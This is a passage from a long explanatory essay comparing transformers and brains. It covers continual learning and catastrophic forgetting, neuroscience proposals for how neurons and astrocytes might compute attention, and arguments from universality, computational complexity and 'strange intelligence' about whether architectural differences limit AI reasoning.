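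Sutskever expects models to benefit from a value function, which estimates partway through a task whether things are going well. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suspects that emotions serve this purpose in people, and recalls a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles but took hours to choose his socks. But he thinks a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so he doesn't offer it as the answer to poor generalisation. He says he has ideas about the answer but won't discuss them in public.

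Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is more open about his alternative. He thinks AI should learn to predict the world at a more abstract level than words or pixels. If a full mug falls off a table, a system that predicts video has to predict the shape of every splash, although for most purposes it matters only that the mug will break and the floor will be wet. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, compresses what it observes and predicts the compressed version, which leaves out such details. His start-up, AMI Labs, wants to build such models that also predict the results of actions, so that an agent can test a plan before carrying it out.

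*Transformer* reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command. The system succeeded in learning something general, but such planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Although the "A" in JEPA stands for "architecture", JEPA mainly changes what a network learns to predict, and V-JEPA 2 contains transformers. If LeCun is right, the problem is more in the training than in attention.

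### Why networks forget

Sutskever imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who goes out and learns to be a doctor or a programmer, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job. A model with frozen weights can't learn that way, and unfreezing the weights causes a new problem.

A network with two weights shows how learning a new fact can damage an old one. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1. For the input (1, 1), the network correctly gives 2. We then train it only on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. The second weight is multiplied by zero, so training leaves it unchanged and raises the first weight to 3. The network now gets the new fact right but gives 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would have fit both facts, but the new fact alone produced no error that would change the second weight.

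Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, so attention can't be the cause. It comes from the learning rule, which changes shared weights to fit whatever data it gets. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces forgetting, and in the small network it would lead to the weights that satisfy both facts. But developers then have to train on old examples again whenever they teach the network something new.

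The brain seems to split learning between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, and the cortex, which changes more gradually. Storing facts separately would help the small network too. If one fact used only the first weight and the other used only the second, learning one could not damage the other.

Engineers get some of this benefit from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. The model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. But such a small addition can change W in only a few directions, and it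 works poorly when the model's skills need to change a lot.

### What notes can replace

Developers can also give a model new information without changing its weights, by putting the information in the input. Several models accept one to two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels. Software can save notes in a database and insert the relevant ones into later conversations. Without such notes, the model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to a form of amnesia.

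Notes work well for facts, such as a user's preferences or the cause of yesterday's bug. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that notes can't replace slowly learning new ways of thinking. No set of notes would turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years in between.

Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers train a model after removing everything about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from its training text. They then put textbooks on the subject in its input and ask questions that go beyond the books. He predicts that the model would fail. Understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. The model has to work all this out well enough to write a useful token in one forward pass. Its weights don't change between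 passes, so the books and any notes it has written are as unfamiliar on the next pass as before. If a student had the same books, her synapses would change over months of study, and pages that were gibberish at first would begin to make sense.

Byrnes also doubts that a model can acquire continual learning by imitating people who have it. Suppose a transformer is shown a program mastering an Atari game over a million weight updates. The transformer may be able to copy how the trained program plays, but to copy how it learned, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those updates while its own weights stayed frozen.

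A commenter replied that written text can carry understanding from one pass to the next. The model could write an explanation of matrices suited to itself, and later passes could process it in their early layers and move on to something harder. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that help later passes do this. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations and the model's own notes are only more text.

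Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it, and it would be difficult to run because so much of science uses linear algebra. His conclusion doesn't follow from the architecture alone, because how much a model can get out of an explanation in one pass depends on how well training has prepared it to use explanations. Still, each pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much unfamiliar material the model can work through. So although developers choose to freeze the weights, notes are a limited substitute for updating them partly because of the architecture.

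Several groups have tried to let some of the weights change. Google's Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a network fast weights for new information and slow ones that protect old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just made models forget a little less. In February 2026 the company Sakana presented Doc-to-LoRA, in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a LoRA addition for another. Byrnes liked such ideas but didn't think they amounted to real continual learning.

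SSI may be working on the same problem. In July 2026, Sutskever said that its research focused on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, a Russian report on Nvidia's investment in the company. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that an investor expected a launch within about a week, and that outside experts believed the model would update its weights as it read, though Sutskever had said nothing about it.

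Others think developers don't need a breakthrough. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that models will get better at keeping and using notes, and that this will become quite useful as continual learning over 2026 and 2027. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looks. If most valuable work uses concepts already in the training data, they could be right even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra.

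### What models get wrong

Critics also point to mistakes that transformers make but people rarely do. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on these mistakes. It calls some of them fundamental, meaning that they are usually intrinsic to the architecture and affect many tasks. Others are limited to a particular domain, or appear only when someone slightly changes the question.

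Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind* presented the survey as evidence that the transformer architecture may limit how intelligent AI can get. It quoted the survey as attributing failures to "an inability of holistic planning and in-depth thinking". The survey uses that phrase to explain only one kind of failure, in which a model knows two facts but can't combine them. Song and colleagues attribute other failures to a mixture of causes, many of them in the training.

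A model that has learned "A is B" often can't infer that B is A, a failure called the reversal curse. GPT models have this problem, but BERT, an older transformer that learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, does not. Both use attention, so left-to-right training is a more likely cause than attention. Researchers have reduced the problem by adding reversed sentences to the training data.

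Other failures have more to do with the design. The mask that hides later positions can make a model's answer depend on the order of the information it receives, whatever data it trained on. Models seem to miscount letters partly because text is split into tokens and partly because of how they mark positions. In multiplication, models have gotten the first digit of the answer right more often than the last, even though the last digit needs only one small multiplication. For example, 347 × 286 ends in 2 because 7 × 6 is 42. This suggests that the models were estimating the size of the answer instead of following the method taught in school. Training them to write the digits in reverse order helps.

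The newest models in the survey are OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, from 2024 and early 2025, so it can't settle which failures remain in the models of late 2026. Some failures had already become less severe by early 2025. GPT-3 largely failed tests of whether it could work out what another person believes. o1-mini passed many of the standard ones, though small changes to the questions could still lead it to wrong answers. Chain of thought also helps models combine facts. Order effects that come from the mask are harder to train away and may well last as long as developers keep the mask.

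Peiyang Song, who co-wrote the survey, told Live Science that scaling alone was unlikely to fix every failure, but that language models were clearly part of the route to human-level AI. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, who did not work on the survey, said that researchers had basically found the limits of transformers, and that chain of thought was still only next-token prediction. But in Marr's terms, predicting the next token is what a model computes, and many different algorithms could do that, including some that deserve to be called reasoning.

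## The case that brains may already compute something like attention

In *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, the neuroscientist blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) argues that transformers are the best computational model anyone has of language and reasoning, and that their inventors, who were working on translation, may have found something brain-like by accident. Neuroskeptic doesn't claim that the brain is a transformer, and calls it an open question whether the brain uses a similar mechanism.

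Brains and transformers both succeed at language, but this is weak evidence that brains compute something like attention, because different algorithms can do the same computation, as in Marr's example of depth perception. General resemblances are also weak evidence. The review *Brain-AI convergence* lists four parallels between transformers and the cortex: both combine information over time, both repeat a fairly uniform circuit that can do many jobs, both learn from prediction errors, and both select information according to context. A recurrent network could share the first three, so the case for attention in particular depends on the fourth. The best reason to take the idea seriously is that attention is mathematically close to an old theory of how synapses store memories.

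### Attention as a memory made of synapses

In Hebbian learning, which takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Suppose that one group of neurons represents a key k and sends synapses to a second group, which represents a value v. If each synapse strengthens by the product of the activity at its two ends, the table of synapse strengths changes by vkᵀ, a matrix that contains every number in v multiplied by every number in k. After several pairs, the synapses hold

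M = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

To read from this memory, the network sets the first group's activity to a query q. The second group then receives

Mq = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q)

Retrieval weights each stored value by the dot product of its key and the query. This is attention without the softmax or the division by √d, which only changes the scale.

Suppose the network stores the key (1, 0) with the value (1, 0), and the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value (0, 1). The first pair adds a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the second adds one with rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so M has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the query is the first key, the output is (1, 0.6), which is the first value plus 0.6 times the second. The second value contributes because the two keys overlap.

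Multiplying the query by 10 doesn't help, because the output becomes (10, 6), which mixes the values in the same proportions. Softmax would turn the scores of 10 and 6 into weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the output would be about (0.98, 0.02), nearly a clean copy of the first value. Exponentiating the scores increases the best match's share of the weight, and dividing by the total keeps the weights summing to 1 however many pairs the network has stored.

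Softmax is also the hard part to build from neurons. With the plain sum, the network can add each key-value pair to M and then discard the pair, because the query is applied only at the end. Once each score goes through an exponential, no fixed matrix M gives the right answer for every query. The division in softmax also needs a total over all the stored keys, but a synapse responds only to the chemicals and voltages around it.

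Because M changes with every new pair, it is an example of the fast weights that Hinton thinks language models are missing. The algebra suggests that transformers already have something similar. The keys and values that a model computes for its current input do the same job as M, with less interference between memories, but they don't outlast the input.

### Cells that map a room

The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, so it is an obvious place to look for such a memory. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) starts from an existing model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. The model moves around a grid and predicts what is at the next position. If it starts at a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, it should predict the cat after a step west, even though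 it has never taken that step.

One part of the model keeps track of location by adding up movements. Another uses a Hebbian matrix to link each location to the model's observation there. Whittington and colleagues showed that, without one nonlinear function, a single retrieval step reduces to the formula for Mq, with locations as the keys and queries and observations as the values. The location signal serves the same role as the vector that marks a token's position in a transformer.

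Whittington and colleagues then built a transformer version with the full softmax, which computed its position vectors recurrently using a learned matrix for each direction of movement. The original model had needed up to 50,000 training updates, while the new one had learned the task well by 20,000, when they stopped training. They warned that this wasn't a fair comparison because they hadn't tuned the original for speed. The position vectors also developed patterns like those of grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal explores. They also report a match with place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

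The grid-like patterns are weaker evidence that brains compute something like attention than they first appear. They arose in the position vectors, which came from a recurrent loop that standard transformers don't have, and researchers had already found similar patterns in recurrent networks. Whittington and colleagues base their claim on the equations, not on the matching cells. Those equations relate a transformer to a model of the hippocampus, so the conclusion depends on how accurate that model is.

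According to *Time-Local Transformer*, Gershman and colleagues have suggested that the hippocampus handles keys, which need to be easy to tell apart, while the cortex handles values, which need to be accurate. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also compares attention to the hippocampus, in function but not in anatomy, and treats both as components of a larger system. If that is right, finding attention in the brain would not show that a transformer has everything a brain has, because the transformer might have only a very large version of one part.

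### Dividing by the total

To compute a true softmax, some part of the brain would have to add up the matches across many synapses. *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023) proposes that this is the role of astrocytes, brain cells that biologists long regarded as passive support cells. A single human astrocyte can cover between 270,000 and 2 million synapses, so it can respond to far more activity than any one synapse can.

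Their network first deals with the exponential. It passes keys and queries through a layer of neurons that applies a function φ, chosen so that φ(k) · φ(q) is approximately e raised to the power k · q. With that done, a Hebbian matrix can store the pairs again, using φ(k) in place of k. While the network writes the pairs into its synapses, the connections from neurons to the astrocyte add up φ(k) for all the keys. When a query arrives, the calcium level in the astrocyte becomes proportional to the total of all the matches, and the astrocyte weakens the synapses by that factor. The output is

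Σ vᵢ(φ(kᵢ) · φ(q)) / Σ φ(kⱼ) · φ(q)

which is approximately softmax attention.

In simulations, the network's output was very close to a transformer's when the layer that computes φ was 5 to 10 times as wide as the token vectors. Kozachkov and colleagues also copied weights from ALBERT, a small language model, and fed in the first 200 words of their abstract. With enough neurons, the simulated astrocyte's signal closely followed the totals that ALBERT's softmax divides by. In a 2025 follow-up, *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov described a related network that settles into states approximating the output of attention.

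Some of the biology fits the idea that astrocytes help brains compute something like attention. Astrocytes wrap around as many as 60 percent of the synapses between axons and dendrites in the hippocampus, and biologists have seen them scale the strengths of a set of synapses in the hypothalamus by a common factor. They can respond within a few hundred milliseconds, but speed is still a problem because the connections from neurons to astrocytes would also have to change quickly to store the words of a sentence as they arrive. When Kozachkov and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had observed such changes in under a second, possibly because recording methods were too slow to detect them.

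The same paper also describes a possible circuit in which an inhibitory neuron, rather than an astrocyte, does the division by letting current leak out of a dendrite, though researchers dispute whether this kind of inhibition divides.

The exponential could also come from a different kind of memory. In 2021 Trenton Bricken and Cengiz Pehlevan showed that attention approximates sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva published in 1988 and others have compared with the cerebellum. This memory has a huge number of storage locations, each with an address. It writes a pattern to every location whose address is close to the pattern's key, and reads from every location close to the query. The number of locations close to both falls roughly exponentially as the query moves away from the key. Adding up the contents of the locations it reads therefore weights each pattern much as softmax does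 before the division.

### Many queries at once

Ellwood (2024), in *Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention*, points out that hippocampal models compare one query at a time with stored memories, while a transformer compares many queries with many keys at once. Sending the same key to many brain regions would also be a problem, because the synapses on each route would change the pattern of activity differently.

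Ellwood solves this by representing keys and queries with the timing of spikes, which doesn't depend on the strength of a synapse. A neuron's spikes are the query, and they spread back into its dendrites. Each incoming axon carries a key. If an axon's spikes arrive just before the neuron's own, calcium flows into the spine, the tiny bump on the dendrite where the two cells meet. A large amount of calcium makes that synapse much stronger for a few seconds. The axon then sends a second burst of spikes, the value, and the strengthened synapse makes the neuron fire in the same pattern.

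Ellwood tested this in a detailed simulation of one neuron that received input from 150 axons, one of which matched the query. He set the threshold for strengthening a synapse so high that in 90 percent of trials none of the other 149 axons crossed it. The matching axon crossed it 45 percent of the time when the comparison lasted half a second, 82 percent when it lasted one second and 98 percent when it lasted two.

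At that pace, ten comparisons in a row would take 5 to 20 seconds. People answer simple questions much faster, so ordinary conversation can't depend on many such steps in sequence. The simulation also replaces softmax with an all-or-nothing threshold, and Ellwood expects it to fail with thousands of independent axons without substantial changes. It requires the matching synapse to become eight times stronger almost at once, and he knew of no experiment that had found such a large, rapid increase that depends on the receiving neuron's activity.

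König and Negrello work at a larger scale, the cortical column. They match the parts of a transformer to the connections between the cortex's six layers, and they list where the comparison is loose.

| Part of a transformer | Proposed counterpart in the cortex | Where the comparison is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The momentary activity of one column | Activity varies continuously, with no fixed vocabulary |
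| Query | Feedback from higher areas, arriving in layer 1 | A transformer has no such feedback during a forward pass |
| Key | Sideways signals from nearby columns in layers 2, 3 and 5 | Long-lasting wiring may partly settle the match in advance |
| Value | Signals from layer 4 up to layers 2 and 3 | Most synapses on the cells that receive sensory input come from within the cortex |
| Softmax | Inhibitory neurons that make matches compete | The competition is local and only approximates softmax |
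| Heads | Groups of neurons within a column | The groups are not separate modules |
| Stack of layers | The hierarchy of cortical areas | Signals also loop within and between areas |

König and Negrello propose that queries and keys meet in the dendrites of pyramidal neurons, large cells whose branches reach up into layer 1. Experiments have shown that such a cell can produce a burst of spikes when signals arrive at its top while its body is firing. In their account, this coincidence registers a match. Inhibitory neurons would then suppress the weaker matches, and the result would turn the flow of values up or down.

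In the March 2026 version, König and Negrello treated the column as the token. In the October version, the token is the column's activity, and the column's wiring corresponds to a transformer layer. In March they also said that redrawing the transformer to fit a column left the transformer's computation unchanged, but they now describe the redrawing as a deliberate extension. The ease of these changes shows how loosely the anatomy constrains the analogy. Arno Granier and Walter Senn, whose work König and Negrello discuss, use another mapping, in which each attention head corresponds to a whole cortical area.

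Some evidence from the visual cortex suggests that experience shapes which cells influence each other. Neurons there respond to edges at particular angles. When edges often appear together in videos of natural scenes, the neurons that respond to them tend to be linked by long-range connections and to fire in rhythm. This fits the idea that the cortex learns which keys suit which queries. But it doesn't show that the cortex computes new weights for every input, as attention does, because a network with fixed weights would show the same pattern.

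The brain also needs a way to keep earlier inputs available, since spoken words arrive one at a time. Terrence Sejnowski, Lyle Muller and Patricia Churchland suggested in 2024 that waves of activity travelling across the cortex could do this. A wave from an earlier word has travelled further than one from a later word, so the pattern across the cortex at any moment records the recent past. This would give the brain the kind of temporal context a transformer gets by taking in a whole passage, but it doesn't explain how the brain would match queries to keys.

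### A network built to fit both descriptions

The AI company Pathway designed a language model that can also be described as a network of neurons (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025, *The Dragon Hatchling*). Its neurons have two sets of connections. One set is fixed after training, like ordinary weights. The other changes by a Hebbian rule as the model processes text, and serves as its working memory.

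They explain the design in terms of logic. A connection from neuron i to neuron j stands for the rule "if i, then j", with a strength σ. If the belief in i is 0.5 and σ is 0.4, the rule adds 0.2 to the belief in j. When activity in i comes before activity in j, σ increases by the product of the two activities. Applying the rule reads from the matrix M, and increasing σ writes to it. Connections can also store more than neurons can. A recurrent network that stores its state in 1,000 neurons has 1,000 numbers, while the connections among those neurons could hold a million.

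The version that runs on graphics chips uses attention without the softmax. At sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights, it performed about as well on language and translation as GPT-2-type transformers of the same size trained on the same data, so a more brain-like memory did not make the model noticeably worse at that scale. However, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the result doesn't show whether the design would keep up with transformers hundreds of times larger.

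Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tested a descendant of the Dragon Hatchling on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The system stores the examples in its recurrent memory, then processes the new grid in a loop without writing a chain of thought. With only 150 million weights, it solved 118 of 400 puzzles (29.5 percent) within two attempts each. Engdahl and colleagues put the cost at $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, solved 34.2 percent at about 11 times the cost, and many other models score far higher.

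Engdahl and colleagues also made simpler puzzles to test what the system could learn from examples. In one kind, the examples defined a new scheme for replacing colours, with two to eight replacements to remember. This is almost a pure test of storing keys with values, and the system got all 96 answers right on its first attempt. In another, it had to sort coloured bars by height after seeing examples with two to four bars. It made almost no mistakes with up to five bars, but with eight it got only 1 answer in 24 right. In a follow-up test, adding an example with eight bars raised its score from 0 to 13 out of 24. So the system's memory seems to work well, but it still has trouble with long procedures.

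The outside auditors who reproduced the main score are also co-authors of the paper. But Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, told Live Science (*New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*) that he had replicated the result himself. The cost comparison is less convincing, because Pathway trained its system specifically on this kind of puzzle, while Luna is a general language model. Pathway also keeps the exact update rules secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the performance comes from the Hebbian memory and how much from the looping or the training data. The company plans to scale the design up to 600 billion weights and build a full language model with it, which would be a much better test.

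Even if that succeeds, it won't reveal how the brain works. Engdahl and colleagues call the design "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative".

### Whether brains actually do it

All these proposals face the objection that showing how neurons could implement attention doesn't show that they do. Neurons are so versatile that a clever theorist could probably build almost any computation out of them. Kozachkov and colleagues consider it a strength that their model can approximate every possible transformer, but because the model is so general, we learn little from it about what any particular part of the brain is doing.

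The proposals also conflict with each other. The division by the total happens in astrocytes in one proposal and among inhibitory neurons in another, while Ellwood's has no such division. Different parts of the brain might use different mechanisms, as Kozachkov and colleagues suggest, but that would make the general hypothesis harder to refute.

It is also unclear how brains would learn to compute attention. Kozachkov and colleagues took their weights from transformers already trained by backpropagation. König and Negrello suggest local rules by which synapses might learn to match queries with keys, but they haven't yet built a model that learns this way. Ellwood considers the problem unsolved, but notes that it is unsolved for more traditional theories of the brain too.

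Biologists have mostly confirmed the components of these theories in living tissue. Dendrites detect coincidences, inhibitory neurons make their neighbours compete, astrocytes adjust synapses, and grid cells exist. These findings all came before the theories that now use them, and they fit other accounts of the brain equally well. The predictions that would distinguish attention from those accounts are newer, and none of these papers tests them in tissue. Kozachkov and colleagues rely on simulations, as does Ellwood, and König and Negrello report no new data.

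Kozachkov and colleagues describe a result that would count against their proposal. Researchers could train an animal and a transformer on the same memory task, then switch off astrocytes in the animal's hippocampus. If the animal's brain activity resembled the activity in the transformer as closely as before, astrocytes would probably not be doing the division. In 2023 nobody could switch off astrocytes selectively and reversibly enough to try this. The test also assumes that similar activity is a sign of similar computation, and a later section on brain recordings covers reasons to doubt that.

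König and Negrello propose using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and must notice when the rule changes without warning. The cards stay the same, so changing the rule should alter the query but not the sensory input. Disrupting the feedback that carries the query should make people worse at switching rules. Disrupting the sideways connections should leave them knowing the rule but unable to match cards by it, and disrupting the values should interfere with the selected response.

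An ordinary recurrent network with separate groups of neurons for rules, cards and responses might also produce all three effects. A stricter experiment would test whether the operations happen in the order that attention requires. Researchers would record from all three pathways while adding a card that matches the rule better than the others. The match should appear first, then the inhibition, and then a change in the flow of values. The original card's influence should fall even though its match with the rule hasn't changed, and blocking the inhibitory neurons should restore that influence. The same should happen with rules and cards that the subject has never seen together, because attention doesn't need a separate connection for each combination.

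If the cortex passed that test, attention would no longer count as a new mode of reasoning, but transformers might still differ from brains in how much they can attend to. Ellwood's simulated neuron compares its query with 150 keys, while some language models can compare a query with a million.

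## The case that the difference does not limit what can be reached

Some philosophers and AI researchers accept that transformers and brains work differently, but think it matters little whether the cortex computes something like attention. They argue that the difference does not permanently prevent either from doing any kind of reasoning, or that it makes it a mistake to rank the two on one scale of intelligence.

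### Any computer can imitate any other

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other such machine given a description of it. A person with unlimited paper and patience could do the same by hand. A transformer with an unlimited chain of thought could do it too, as the next section explains. So in principle, a person and a transformer can each carry out any computation that the other can.

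David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that all thinking is computation, so "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory. He thinks technology can remove these limits, because people could use the same hardware as AGIs to speed up their own thinking. By an AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means a machine that can create explanations, as people do. He was answering the worry that AGIs might be as far above us as we are above insects.

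In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch considered the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that aliens might grasp concepts that human brains can't. If a concept did require a special piece of brain, that piece would communicate with the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the same signals could therefore replace it, and people born without that piece could have the device added.

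In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch writes that a universal computer can in principle emulate anything physical objects do, at any level of detail. Brains are physical objects, so such a computer could also do whatever they do.

Yet Deutsch did not believe the AI of 2019 could think at all, and he expected that researchers would have to stop using testable objectives to train programs. This is consistent with his argument, because a universal machine, such as a laptop, still needs the right program. For a transformer, universality means that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Byrnes and Sutskever mainly criticise how models learn, so universality does not rebut their main criticism.

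### What it costs to imitate

A person could work through a transformer's forward pass with pencil and paper. If the model has a trillion weights and uses each once per token, that takes about a trillion multiplications. At ten seconds each, one token would take more than 300,000 years. A transformer would also be very slow at imitating a brain. If it wrote one token for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, at 100 tokens a second, it would need about 32,000 years to describe the brain at a single moment.

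In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the problem, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, which is polynomial growth. Looking for a proof by checking every string of n bits takes up to 2ⁿ checks, which is exponential growth. If n is 100, the multiplication takes about 10,000 steps, but the search could take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ checks. A computer that checked a billion billion strings a second would need about 40,000 years to check them all, and one twice as fast could handle only one more bit in the same time.

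Aaronson thinks such gaps are so vast that we have to treat them as qualitative. He compares them to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length. The program that checks every string is a good test of the universality argument, because it would eventually find any proof that a mathematician could, but it lacks the mathematician's ability to find proofs in a reasonable time. It therefore makes sense to call a way of reasoning qualitatively new if it greatly reduces the time needed to solve a problem, even if a slower method already existed.

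A defender of universality can reply that the type of machine rarely makes an exponential difference to how long a problem takes. Aaronson notes that whether a problem takes polynomial or exponential time is the same for almost all types of computer, with quantum computers a possible exception. If the brain is an ordinary computer, neither it nor a transformer should have an exponential advantage when both use the best algorithm for a problem. But the difference in speed can still be enormous. A person with a pencil is slower than a chip only by a constant factor, which complexity theorists usually ignore, but a system that is a million times slower takes about 2,700 years to do what the faster one does in a day.

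Deutsch answers that people can use the faster machines themselves. Patel objected that nobody can expand a brain's memory and speed so easily. Another question is who would understand the result. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A commenter in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replied that the understanding would then belong to the person and the pencil together. A kindergarten child could learn the symbol manipulations of logic without any idea of what they were for. The commenter agreed that someone whose brain gradually merged with better hardware might come to understand anything, but doubted that they could explain it to their present self. That seems right, and it makes Deutsch's argument more convincing about what people could eventually understand than about what they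 can understand now.

### Finite machines

A true universal machine has unlimited memory, and no brain or computer does. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly with Yann LeCun over this point in December 2025. LeCun had called the generality of human intelligence an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied that brains and large AI models are both approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

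In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), LeCun and three co-authors respond that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. For example, a situation with 100 features, each present or absent, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. Writing down an arbitrary rule that gives a yes or no for every combination would take about 10³⁰ bits, or more than ten million billion for every synapse in the brain.

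This proves less than it seems to, because nearly all of those rules have no pattern and nobody would want to learn them. It matters more whether brains and transformers can handle the same *useful* rules. Chess suggests that two finite machines may not. LeCun says people are bad at it because they can't hold enough of the tree of possible moves in memory, while ordinary computers easily beat the best human players. Hassabis answered that it was amazing that people had invented chess at all. Both can be right. Two machines may have the same range in principle but cover different parts of it in practice, and then the difference between them matters.

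### The same ability by other means

A second argument relies on what philosophers call multiple realisation, the idea that different mechanisms can produce the same ability. For example, Marr's cash register and the child who adds by hand can both do addition, though they use different mechanisms. The Transmitter essay *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* applies the idea to transformers, which it describes as surprisingly powerful and strikingly unlike brains.

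According to the essay, transformers are in a sense "timeless". Unlike a recurrent network, which takes in a passage step by step, a transformer has all of it available at once and has no internal sense of time passing. ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada, unless it ran a separate program to do the waiting. The success of such a system is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require the brain's way of handling time. (The essay also calls attention awkward to build from neurons, which the proposals in the previous section give some reason to doubt.)

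This shows that a difference in mechanism need not matter, but this one still might. Propellers and jets both make aircraft fly, but propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, so the two have different limits. Someone who had seen only slow flights would have no reason to suspect this. Similarly, a transformer that matches people on today's tasks could later fall behind them or go far beyond them. The request to wait ten seconds is a small example of mechanism affecting ability, though a clock is easy to add.

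Two mechanisms may produce the same ability while one uses far less time or energy. Antikythera's *Generality*, a book chapter by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, compares how people and bees find flowers. Many parts of the human visual cortex search at once, so the red flowers in a field stand out in a fraction of a second. A bee, with its tiny brain, has to examine flowers one at a time. The bee's method is still better for collecting nectar, because a person would use more energy walking between the flowers than the nectar contains. Speed matters more to an animal that hunts. Agüera y Arcas suggests that small brains often do in many slow steps what large brains do in parallel, and that a language model can work either way, by answering at once or by writing a chain of thought. If he is right, knowing that a system has an ability tells us little unless we also know how quickly it can use that ability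 and what resources it needs to do so.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, object to putting people and AI on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. They think any single score is arbitrary because there are so many possible goals and no correct way to weight them.

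Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in a pattern that people don't have, sometimes within a single field. "Familiar" intelligence is just intelligence that resembles our own. Whether such an uneven system ranks above a more even one can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose that system A scores 90 on one kind of task and 30 on another, while system B scores 60 on both. They tie if the tasks count equally. A wins by 66 to 60 if the first task counts for 60 percent, and loses by 54 to 60 if it counts for 40 percent.

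On this view, a bizarre mistake does not show that a system is unintelligent. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the classifiers understood nothing. People also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from those that people lack general intelligence. High test scores are also inconclusive, because an IQ test may be a guide to a person's wider abilities only to the extent that certain skills tend to go together in people, and those skills may not go together in a machine.

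Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture. This would make superintelligence less likely, at least if it has to beat people at virtually everything. But the prediction doesn't follow from the rest of their view. Two systems can have different relative strengths even if one is better at everything. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, yet people have no advantage over it in arithmetic.

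### Whether one scale fits

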